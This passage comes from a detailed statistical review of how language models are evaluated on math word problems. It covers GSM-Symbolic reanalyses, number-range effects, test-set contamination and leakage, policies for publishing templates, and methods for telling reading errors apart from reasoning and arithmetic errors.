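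Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning". They think a model matches a question to similar ones from its training data and copies the steps, which would make it sensitive to details that shouldn't matter.

### How much information 5,000 instances contain

The first thing to check is how precise these scores are. Extra instances of a template add less information than new templates, and how much less depends on the *within-template correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if the result on one instance says nothing about the others, and 1 if a model always solves either all instances of a template or none. With n instances per template, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent questions by a factor called the *design effect*:

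1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With 50 instances per template and a correlation of 0.5 between instances of the same template, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 5,000 instances are therefore equivalent to 5,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 196, independent questions. Ten instances per template would be equivalent to about 182, and an unlimited number to only 200.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, and the published scores make it possible to estimate it. If every answer were an independent toss of the same biased coin, with probability p of being correct, the variance of the score on a 100-question set would be p(1 − p)/100. The real variance is smaller, because every set contains the same mix of easy and hard templates. If s is the standard deviation across sets, then

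ρ ≈ 1 − 100s² ÷ (p(1 − p)).

For Gemma2-9b-it, s is 0.0299 and p is 0.791, so the formula gives 0.46. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment with 20 of the open models. For their results, the formula gives values between about 0.2 and 0.7, with a median of 0.5.

The larger problem is that there are only 100 original questions. A model that scores 95% on them has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100), or about 2.2 points, and generating more new versions doesn't reduce it. Comparing original and new questions from the same templates helps somewhat, because differences in difficulty between templates cancel out. The uncertainty in the comparison is then close to the standard deviation across sets, since the original questions are in effect one more set.

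Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact in their significance test. Gemma2-9b-it's average score over 50 sets has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so its drop of 7.9 points looks like 19 standard errors. Allowing for the noise in the original score reduces this to about 2.6. That is still a notable drop, but the same calculation gives only 1.7 standard errors for Phi-3.5-mini and 1.8 for o1-preview.

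### The 2025 reanalysis

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, questions most of the original findings. It first argues that Gemma2-9B's scores vary across sets no more than one would expect from chance. If a model has a 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Across fifty such sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points, compared with about 12 for Gemma2-9B.

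The post uses the same coin-flip explanation for the growing spread on longer questions, since results vary most when the chance of success is near 50%. This correctly predicts that the spread increases but underestimates by how much. As Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy falls from 84.4% with one clause removed to 41.8% with two added, the predicted standard deviation rises from 3.6 to 4.9 points, while the reported one rises from 2.4 to 6.0. The true standard deviation for sets of 100 independent questions can't exceed 5.0 points, so the sets with two added clauses may have been smaller.

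The post then tests each model separately, using Fisher's exact test to compare the original and new scores. Only four of the 25 models show a significant difference at the 5% level. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 do worse on the new questions, and Llama3-8b does better. This test doesn't account for both scores coming from the same templates, so it can miss real drops.

Two of these four results probably come from an error in the published table. Five base models have the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which is very unlikely to be chance. As a result, Gemma-7b appears to fall from 50% on the original questions to 25.6% on the new ones, the same score as its tuned version, and Llama3-8b appears to improve from 61% to 74.6%. In the rerun, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, and Llama3-8b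 fell from 55.0% to 47.4%. Długosz and colleagues attribute the differences between their scores and the published ones mainly to model versions, but the largest differences are in the rows with repeated values.

Most of the scores fall, although few models show a significant drop individually. The post tests the overall trend on seven roughly independent models, one from each family. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, is 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. This is weak evidence of a general drop. All the models answered the same questions, so every score would fall together if the original numbers happened to be easy.

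There is some evidence that the original numbers were easier. In the original question behind one printed template, a child has 62 toys in total and the answer is 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original question. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values met each template's conditions, but apparently not that they fell within its ranges.

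The post estimates how much larger numbers could lower scores by testing two models on bare addition. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference is only 0.8 points. These figures come from a single template, and models may add more reliably when they write out a full solution, so the test shows only that larger numbers could explain much of a drop.

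### A test that accounts for the templates

Długosz and colleagues could go further because they had the result of every question. They used a *mixed model*, a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × new + u(template)

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The variable "new" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a resampled one, and u is the template's difficulty. An odds ratio, e^b, of 0.5 means that new names and numbers halve the odds of a correct answer within a template. The uncertainty estimate comes from repeating the analysis 2,000 times, each time drawing whole templates at random with replacement.

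Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, and all eight scored lower on the new versions. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average, so Długosz and colleagues also corrected for multiple tests. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

They conclude that the effect is much less common than the original paper implied. But a drop that isn't significant can still be real. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, and the average score across all 20 fell by 5.3 points. If every model had a true drop of 5 points, with an uncertainty of about 3, each would reach significance only about 38% of the time, so we would expect about eight significant drops. The result therefore fits a moderate drop in all the models as well as a larger drop in some of them.

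### The effect of larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues found that the integers in the new questions were generally larger than those in the originals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.12, so at some cut-off, the share of integers below it was 12 percentage points lower in the new questions. Their test overstates the certainty of this shift because it assumes that every integer is independent, but the shift is consistent with the toy template.

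To see whether this affected the scores, they gave each question a *digit load*. This is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all integers written in digits:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

Two revenue figures of 500 and 520 contribute 2.70 + 2.72 = 5.42. Multiplying both by ten raises this to 7.42, because each extra digit adds 1. The measure leaves out fractions and words such as "twice", and doesn't depend on which calculations the answer requires.

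The table shows the eight models with a significant change, and whether that change was still significant (before correction for multiple tests) after digit load was added to the regression to account for larger numbers.

| Model | Original | New | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for digit load | Still significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
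| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama3-8b | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

After accounting for larger numbers, the drops are no longer statistically significant in half the models, but the odds ratios show that larger numbers don't fully explain those drops. On the log-odds scale, digit load accounts for about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini, about a fifth in Gemma-2b, and almost none in Gemma2-9b, Mathstral-7B and Llama3-8b.

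The range of the new numbers can also strongly affect scores. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, made 250 templates from GSM8K and drew numbers from 1 to 99 for one set of questions and from 1 to 9,999 for another. Llama-3.1-70B scored 97.2% on the original questions, 88.8% with the narrow range and 52.1% with the wide one. Llama-3-8B fell from 88.0% to 64.6% and then 28.9%.

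These drops are far too large to be chance. However, Yang and colleagues took their original questions from GSM8K's training set, which developers may legitimately have used to train their models, so the original scores may be inflated. Even the narrow range can make a question harder, for example by replacing 5 × 2 with 67 × 48. The size of the drop therefore depends on the number ranges that the benchmark's builder chooses.

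### Other prompts, and letting Python do the arithmetic

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight affected models with four other prompts. A simple prompt reworded the solved examples. A structured prompt made the model list the given values and the target before solving. The other two prompts asked for a Python function, again in a simple and a structured form, and a Python interpreter then ran it. The averages for the eight models are:

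| Prompt | Original questions | New versions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 55% | 46% | −9 points |
| Simple wording | 44% | 40% | −4 points |
| Structured wording | 48% | 45% | −3 points |
| Simple code | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Structured code | 56% | 55% | −1 point |

For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four prompts. It remained significant for Phi-2 with both wording prompts, Gemma-2b with the simple wording, and Phi-3.5-mini with the simple code prompt, where the p-value was just under 0.05.

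The gap was likely to shrink somewhat under any new prompt. Długosz and colleagues chose these models because of their significant drops, and a model is more likely to show one if it happened to do well on the 100 originals. With another prompt, some of that luck disappears and the original score falls. The two wording prompts fit this pattern, since the gap narrowed mostly because the original scores fell. Llama3-8b also did badly with these prompts, leaving many answers empty, and its original score dropped from 55% to 21% and 16%.

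Luck is a less likely explanation for the code results, because scores on the new versions, averaged over 5,000 questions, rose by 9 points while the original scores stayed about the same. With simple code, Phi-2 went from 39.7% to 66.6% on the new versions, but only from 60% to 63% on the originals. Without code, it could evidently set up many of the new problems correctly but then got the arithmetic wrong. Memorisation could still have played a part, for instance if Phi-2 remembered the results of the original calculations.

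Długosz and colleagues suggest a different weakness for each of several models. Gemma-2b, for example, may have trouble keeping track of which value belongs to which object. They present these as hypotheses, and the evidence is weak. Gemma-2b never scored above 21%, and the weakness suggested for it depends on which of a few comparisons crossed the 5% threshold.

### What an average over random draws can hide

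The studies so far measure how often a model fails on typical draws, but an average can hide a weakness that affects only some values. Suppose revenue falls in 5% of the revenue template's instances, and a model's only error is to leave out the minus sign every time. It scores 95% on random draws and 0% on companies with falling revenue. If a model fails on only 1% of the possible values, 50 random draws will include no failures about 61% of the time.

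Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, search for such failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. They kept the number ranges of the GSM-Symbolic templates but added more names and objects. For each template, they first collect up to 200 of the model's own correct solutions. They then score a new instance by how far the model's internal activations, while it writes its solution, are from those for the correct ones. A large distance suggests that the solution has gone wrong. The search works like this:

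1. Start with one instance and change one slot at a time to make candidates, plus some random ones.
2. Use a quick estimate, based only on the question text, to pick 16 candidates for each instance under consideration. About 40% of them are random picks, in case the estimate is poor.
3. Run the model on these and measure the distance.
4. Keep the 16 instances with the largest distances and repeat, for 15 rounds in all.

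For Llama-3.1-8B, median accuracy on the instances the search kept fell to 0% after six rounds. Accuracy across all the instances the search tried was also lower than on the same number of random draws. Compared with the original questions, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy dropped by 17.6% with the search and 9.7% with random draws. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% under the search.

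Mondorf and colleagues also sorted the instances from the search into 20 groups by difficulty. Llama-3.1-70B stayed above 80% in the 16 easiest groups but reached only 42% in the hardest. Part of this decline is built into the method, because the difficulty score measures how unusual the model's own solution is. Wrong solutions tend to be unusual, so the hardest group will contain many wrong answers almost by definition. The search shows that a model fails on some instances of a template it can often solve, but not how common these failures are in practice. It doesn't control for digit load, so some of the hard instances may simply contain larger numbers.

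Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on test questions rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of its failures, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. The training questions must have come from at least 87 of the 99 templates used for the test questions, although Mondorf and colleagues say that they split the data by template. The model therefore became more reliable on familiar templates, but the gain may not carry over to new ones.

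### Which of the original claims survive

The spread across sets is not surprising for models with these scores if each answer is treated as the flip of a biased coin. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this is the wrong comparison for a reasoner. A student who can do grade-school problems but not high-school ones would score 50% on an equal mix, yet would get the same questions right every time. If a model has understood a problem, changing the names shouldn't affect its answer, but it did affect Gemma2-9b's answers even when the numbers stayed the same.

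The claim about inconsistency still holds. Comparing a model's answers to coin flips describes its inconsistency without excusing it, and a correlation of 0.5 means that models often solve some versions of a problem and fail others. The degree of inconsistency varies greatly, though. In the rerun, Gemma2-27b-it got the same result on every version of 56 of the 100 problems, while Gemma-7b did so for only 10. The cause can't be identified from inconsistency alone, since mistakes in copying or arithmetic would also produce it.

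The evidence supports only a weaker version of the claim that scores fall on new numbers. Small open models from 2023 and 2024 lost about five points on average, and larger numbers and arithmetic mistakes probably explain much of that drop. But GPT-4o and o1-mini showed no drop in the original experiment, and most of the newer models tested on the 2026 rewrite of GSM8K scored slightly higher on it than on the original questions.

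The finding that changing the numbers affects scores more than changing the names is plausible, and it is evidence against the simplest form of memorisation. A model that had learned whole questions word for word should also do worse when the names change, but the original scores were close to the average for renamed questions. A model could still have memorised calculations that depend on the original numbers.

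The drop with added clauses is too large to be chance for most of the models, but longer questions also give a model more calculations to get wrong. None of these results proves that models can't reason, and o1-preview's steady scores on longer questions are evidence that this wasn't true of all models at the time. The irrelevant-clause test is stronger evidence of a weakness in reasoning, since all 25 models scored significantly lower on it.

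## Whether fresh numbers protect against exposure in training

A model that met the revenue question in its training data could have memorised any of these:

- the answer, 4.0%
- the worked solution, 520 − 500 = 20 and 20 ÷ 500 = 0.04
- the procedure for calculating percentage change

Resampling the template to 730 and 803 makes a memorised answer useless, but a memorised procedure works as well as before. A memorised worked solution becomes less helpful because copying it gives the old answer of 4.0%, though a model that substitutes the new figures line by line still gets the correct answer of 10.0%.

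A model that knows how to calculate percentage change isn't cheating, because the question tests that skill. But the text-to-SQL splits showed that a model's high score on templates it has trained on is poor evidence of how it would do on new ones.

### Practice on one question helps with others

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half of a benchmark's questions, with step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and the half with no reworked versions in training improved as much as the other half. In a more realistic test, reworked puzzles made up only 500 of 10,000 training examples. Three models still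 scored 10 to 11 points higher on puzzles with no reworked versions in training than they did after training on ordinary examples alone.

The effect varies between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, reworked versions barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. None of these benchmarks is mainly numerical, so they are only indirect evidence about templates like the revenue question.

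Developers usually remove benchmark questions from training data by searching for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworked coding problems in Olmo 3's training data, and no single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of them.

### VeRA's results on 16 models

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 models on original GSM8K questions and the program-checked rewrites described earlier. Each model attempted every question five times, and the table shows the average accuracy.

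| Benchmark | Original questions | New versions | Score on originals | Score on new versions | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 60 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 871 | 79.27% | 79.42% | +0.15 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |

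On GSM8K, the average score barely changed, but the standard deviation across models grew from 0.6 to 2.3 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that near-perfect scores on the original questions had hidden real differences between models. But nearly all of the increase comes from Kimi-K2-thinking, which fell from 95.0% to 86.6%. Without it, the standard deviation on the new versions is 0.8 points. Its AIME results also look odd, since it scored 15.1% overall on harder versions of 14 questions but 45.7% on the versions that a language model had picked as the hardest. Failed or cut-off runs may explain its drop on GSM8K.

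All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and 14 of them lost more on the 2024 exam. GPT-5.1-high, for example, dropped from 92.0% to 75.3% on the 2024 exam but only from 88.7% to 88.3% on the 2025 exam.

GPQA-Diamond is a weak control because many of its new versions only reword the question or change the wrong options, so a model that had memorised the right answer could still give it. Beyond-AIME is a better control because most of its new versions have new numbers. Scores on it fell by just one point, so new numbers don't automatically make a competition problem harder.

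### Why two exams are better evidence than one

A drop on one exam has at least two possible causes. Let E be the part of the original score that came from exposure, and H the part of the drop that occurs because the new versions are harder. Then

drop = E + H,

and a single drop can't separate them. With two exams and the same rewriting procedure, the difference between the drops is

(E₂₀₂₄ − E₂₀₂₅) + (H₂₀₂₄ − H₂₀₂₅).

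If H is equal in both years, meaning the rewriting makes both exams harder by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and exposure has to explain the whole 7.1 points. That explanation is plausible because the 2024 questions had been public for a year longer, but there are reasons to doubt that H is equal.

In one 2024 question, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. Such a rotation always exists with up to three blue corners, because three corners rule out at most six of the seven rotations, and it never exists with five or more. Only the case of four blue corners needs careful counting. The new version has 12 corners, so the cases of four, five and six blue corners all need it, and there are 4,096 colourings instead of 256.

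Gemini-3-Pro solved the octagon problem but failed on the 12-gon. Cheng and colleagues report that it handled up to four coloured corners correctly and went wrong at five. They interpret this as "a lack of genuine reasoning", but a slip in a longer calculation could also explain it.

Another of their examples is harder to explain this way. The original question asks for the number of ways to place black and white chips on a 5 × 5 grid under certain rules, and the answer is 902. The new version is much easier, with a 1 × 2 grid and only two solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking answered 5, which would be correct for a 2 × 2 grid with the same chips. It seems to have treated the grid as square, like the original. This looks like an effect of familiarity, but it is a single example, chosen to illustrate the point.

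Each exam also has only 30 questions, so 7.1 points is about two questions. If 2024 happened to have two more questions whose new versions almost no model can solve, the gap would appear without any exposure. If the drop varies from question to question with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the gap is σ × √(2/30). With σ at 20 points, the standard error is 5.2 points, and a gap of 7.1 would be inconclusive. Testing 16 models doesn't solve this, because they all answered the same questions.

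In a later conference abstract, Cheng and colleagues call the gap statistically significant and say that it doesn't depend on which model writes the templates. Human auditors kept all 220 new versions in this group, so faulty questions are unlikely to be the cause. But a correct question can still be much harder than the one it replaces.

### A second test of the same exams

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) also made new versions of both exams in *VAR-MATH*, but found the opposite order. They worked out answer formulas by hand for the questions where this was possible, 24 from 2024 and 25 from 2025, and generated up to five versions of each question. Their four strongest models lost 2.8 to 4.8 points on 2024 but 6.3 to 6.9 points on 2025, although the 2025 exam was only a few months old. Of nine smaller models, six lost more on 2024 and three lost more on 2025.

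These figures use average accuracy over all versions. Yao and colleagues prefer a stricter score, which counts a question as correct only if the model solves every version, and the drops under this score are much larger. But a model with a 90% chance of solving each version would solve all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even if all five were copies of the original. The strict score usefully measures consistency, but its drop is not evidence of exposure.

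If exposure were the main cause, scores should drop more on the 2024 exam no matter who writes the new versions. The reversal suggests the choice of new numbers matters at least as much as exposure. VeRA's year comparison is still better evidence than a single drop, but it doesn't establish that the models had memorised the 2024 exam.

Testing a capable model whose training data contain neither exam would settle the question. Its E would be zero, so its drops would measure H for each year. If its drop were also 7 points larger on the 2024 exam, exposure would not be needed to explain the gap. Researchers could verify that both exams are absent only for a model with open training data.

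A more practical test would cover more years of exams. If exposure causes the drops, they should be smaller on exams held after a model's training data end, so the change should come at different points for models with different cut-off dates. Differences in exam difficulty would not follow those dates. Cheng and colleagues spent about $3,000 on templates for 270 hard questions, so templates for ten years of AIME (300 questions) would cost roughly $3,300 at the same rate.

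### Models that write out test questions

Sometimes there is direct evidence of exposure. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt.

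The study counts matches at three levels. The loosest requires the complete question, the next adds any answer options or passage, and the strictest adds the reference answer. A match may differ from the original text only in capitalisation and spacing. For GSM8K, the strictest level requires the full question and the final number, but not the worked solution. This table gives the share of each numerical test set that the models reproduced at the strictest level.

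| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| DROP | 3.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was almost certainly trained on the GSM8K test set. It had memorised more than the final answers, since one printed output also included the worked solutions.

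The DROP matches are less convincing. DROP has several questions about each passage, so a model could copy the passage from its prompt and guess another question about it. This would explain why the rates are similar for all four models and lowest for ERNIE. The zeros for MATH-500 (500 competition problems) don't prove that models weren't trained on it, since a model may have seen a question but be unable to recite it.

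Qin and colleagues also recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but this 74-point drop may overstate the effect of memorisation, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. The same figures imply that it got about 92% of the reproduced questions right and about 86% of the others. If the others are a fair comparison, memorisation added only about 5 points to its score. However, the model could have trained on those questions too, so the comparison may not be fair. Running the model on resampled GSM8K templates would be a better test.

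Qin and colleagues say that contamination has worsened sharply within a month. Their evidence for numerical benchmarks comes from one model, which Baidu announced on 5 November in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), and the study has no earlier ERNIE model for comparison. The study's before-and-after evidence comes from coding and other computer tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output mentioned rules that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with 1 task for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

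### What to publish and what to keep private

Cheng and colleagues recommend publishing the templates, programs and sampling rules, and generating new questions after a model has been trained. Other researchers can then check the programs and reproduce the results. Cheng and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the same software can produce training data. But a developer who trains a model on that data can raise its score on every future set of questions from the same templates.

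*MatheMagic* (2025) used a generator with nine transformation rules for mathematics questions and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on examples of each rule. For some rules, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new questions was more than 50 points higher than that of the standard instruction-tuned version. Gains were modest for some more complex rules, and on one rule the fine-tuned model did worse.

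Limiting the number of published instances probably won't protect much against exposure in training. In *FERMAT* (2023), a small model that had trained on about 200,000 questions gained little from 100,000 more based on the same templates, while adding 100,000 from more varied templates improved performance by over 21% in some categories.

A public generator can reveal future answers. VeRA calculates each random seed from the identifiers of the question and generator and a sample number, so anyone with the code and these inputs can work out which numbers a test will use. A builder can prevent this by adding a secret number to the calculation and revealing it after the test. The range of values also has to be large. If both revenue figures are whole numbers from 100 to 999, there are only 810,000 pairs for each item and pair of years, and a developer could generate them all.

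Keeping the templates private gives more protection, because developers can't train models on them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking for mistakes, and expert reviewers had to correct 10% of the *FinChain* templates. The secrecy also weakens with use, since a company that runs its own model can see the questions testers send it and may be able to reconstruct the templates.

A compromise is to publish a random half of the templates. A model that has trained on the public half should do better on it than on the private half. Detecting the difference takes many templates. With 100 templates in each half and a score of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so only a gap of about 11 points or more would be hard to attribute to chance.

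If the seed questions are public, as they are for GSM-Symbolic, a model may have seen them with their solutions in training. Newly written, private seed questions avoid this, but someone has to write them, and publishing the templates later exposes the solution procedures.

Drawing the numbers after a model's release makes it very unlikely that the exact questions were in its training data, provided the random seed was unpredictable and the range of values is large. Builders then have to retest older models on the new questions to keep the scores comparable. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model with web access can search during a test and find a page with the question and its answer. Builders testing such models should therefore publish new questions and answers only after testing is finished.

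## Whether a wrong answer comes from reading, choosing the operation or calculating

A score shows how often a model fails but not why, even on questions it has never seen. To answer the revenue question, the model has to find the right values in the report, choose the right operations and carry out the arithmetic. Suppose the report also lists product revenue, which rose from 300 to 330. This table gives one possible mistake at each stage.

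| Stage | What the model does | Its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Uses the row for product revenue: (330 − 300) ÷ 300 | 10% |
| Choosing the operation | Divides by the later year: (520 − 500) ÷ 520 | 3.85% |
| Calculating | Works out 520 − 500 as 50, then 50 ÷ 500 | 10% |

A strict tolerance marks all three answers wrong, so the cause can't be determined from the score. It can't always be determined from the answer either, since misreading the row and subtracting incorrectly both give 10%. The cause matters when improving the model, because a calculator would prevent only the subtraction error.

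### Comparing runs with and without help

One way to separate the stages is to do part of the work for the model and see how much its score rises. Let r be the chance that it finds the right values, o the chance that it then chooses the right operations, and c the chance that it then calculates correctly.

| What the model gets | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The full report | r × o × c |
| The correct values | o × c |
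| The correct values and a code interpreter | o |

If a model scores 77%, 85.5% and 90% in these three runs, then r is about 0.90 (77 ÷ 85.5), c is 0.95 (85.5 ÷ 90) and o is 0.90. This method can overestimate o because the supplied values can reveal the operation. A model that receives only 500 and 520, for example, has few sensible operations to choose from. Supplying some irrelevant figures as well would reduce this problem.

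A benchmark builder can also test reading directly. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) presents the same multiplication problems as numerals, number words, images and audio, and separately checks whether models perceive the numbers correctly. The models did so more than 99% of the time, even where their multiplication accuracy dropped sharply, so most failures were in the calculation.

Real documents can reverse this pattern, because a model has to find the numbers among many others. In a review of 100 wrong answers from *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark of questions about financial documents, only five were calculation errors, and the most common problem was misunderstanding the document.

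### FinAuditing's extraction and calculation errors

Wang and colleagues score reading and calculating separately in *FINAUDITING*, their benchmark of inconsistent company filings. Each numerical question asks for both the reported figure and the calculated one, such as $100 million and $95 million in the cash example. The grader makes three checks in order and labels the answer by the first one it fails. A wrong format is a structural error, a wrong reported figure is an extraction error, and a wrong calculated figure is a calculation error.

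The best of the 13 models, Fin-o1-14B, answered 13.86% of the questions correctly. For most models, calculation errors made up 70–83% of failures and extraction errors about 10–27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often find the relevant facts but fail at the multi-step arithmetic.

The labels don't support this conclusion, because the extraction check covers only the reported total. To calculate the $95 million, a model also has to find the individual cash items and decide which ones belong in the sum. If it overlooks a $5 million item and correctly adds the rest to get $90 million, the grader records a calculation error.

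The order of the checks can also make a model look better at calculating than it is. Fin-o1-14B had a calculation error rate of only 9%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of reliable numerical reasoning. But 71% of its answers failed the format check, so the grader never checked their calculations. More than a third of the answers that reached the calculation check failed it. This test limited answers to 512 tokens, so some of the format failures may be cut-off responses, as with DeepSeek-R1 on *FinChain*.

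*How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) examines the same scoring scheme in a later competition, the FinReason Cup. Its 332 published practice questions come from the *FINAUDITING* collection and are based on three accounting rules. One rule flags values that should not be negative. In all 110 practice questions based on that rule, a third of the total, the "calculated" answer is just the reported value with its sign reversed.

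One of the two joint winners made 15 errors on the competition's 680 test questions. The grader labelled three of them extraction errors and 12 calculation errors. Fourteen of the 15 were on the negative-value rule, and at most three of those were extraction errors, so at least 11 of the 12 calculation errors came from that rule and involved no arithmetic. The same is true of at least 12 of the other winner's 13 calculation errors. Weaker models may well make more real arithmetic mistakes, but we can't tell from the published rates how many.

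Beskorovainyi also reports the organisers' score for a program that only extracts a figure and reverses its sign. The program scored 19.85% on the competition's development questions, higher than any language model in the original study scored on that study's questions.

### Larger numbers with the same program

Another approach is to keep the gold program fixed and increase only the size of the numbers. If a model then makes more mistakes, they can't be due to a change in the required operations. Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately avoided large numbers, while Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) tested their effect in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

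The GSM-Ranges generator replaces the numbers in 100 GSM8K questions that don't involve division. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the original. Level 2 draws numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to 1–10 million at level 6. If a question multiplies two quantities, only one of them grows. Each level has 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 questions in total.

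To classify a wrong answer, GPT-4o translates the model's written solution into Python, keeping any faulty logic, and software runs the code. If the code gives the right answer, the solution's logic was sound and the model made a *non-logical error*, usually in arithmetic. Otherwise it made a *logical error*. In the revenue example, a solution that miscalculates 520 − 500 becomes code that returns the correct 4.0%, while one that divides by the wrong year's revenue still returns 3.85%. GPT-4o also corrects miscopied digits, but a solution that uses the wrong row would count as a logical error. The method therefore separates calculation errors from other errors, but doesn't distinguish misreading the data from choosing the wrong operation.

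| Model | Logical errors, level 1 | Logical errors, level 6 | Non-logical errors, level 1 | Non-logical errors, level 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini (100 questions per level) | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

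The growth in non-logical errors is expected, but the growth in logical errors is more surprising because the correct method is the same at every level. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that models rarely see large numbers in training and reason less well about them.

Some of this increase may come from grading errors. A manual check found three wrong labels in a sample of 200, so the true error rate could be about 4%. Llama 3.2 3B gave far more wrong answers at level 6 than at level 1, so there were more to mislabel. If every mislabelled answer were an arithmetic error counted as a logical one, mislabelling could explain about 3 points of Llama's 4.9-point increase, but only about 2 points of Gemma's 14.2-point increase. Gemma's increase is therefore probably real.

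Larger numbers seem to make a model less likely to choose the right method on a given attempt, but it can still find that method over many attempts. In a separate test with 100 questions per level, a single attempt by Gemma 2 2B used correct logic on 74% of level 1 questions and 59% of level 6 questions. When the model made 48 attempts at each question, at least one used correct logic on 92% of level 1 questions and 94% of level 6 questions.

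The reasoning model o3-mini performed steadily at all levels, but its average solution grew from 288 tokens at level 1 to 580 at level 6. A limit on answer length would therefore affect it more as the numbers grew.

In *PyraMathBench*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) break word problems into parts instead of changing their numbers. They derived more than 27,000 questions in 14 subcategories from 7,404 problems, to test both number processing and mathematical reasoning. They report that weak calculation and difficulty with abstract questions about numbers both lowered models' scores substantially. They raised Qwen-2.5's score by 5.0 points by training it to call tools more effectively. Asking separate questions makes it easier to locate a weakness, but a model may answer each one correctly and still fail when it has to combine the skills.

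### Arithmetic without tools in 2026

Accuracy on plain arithmetic depends on the model and on how much working it can write out. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers and "write just the answer". They used 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. All the models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code.

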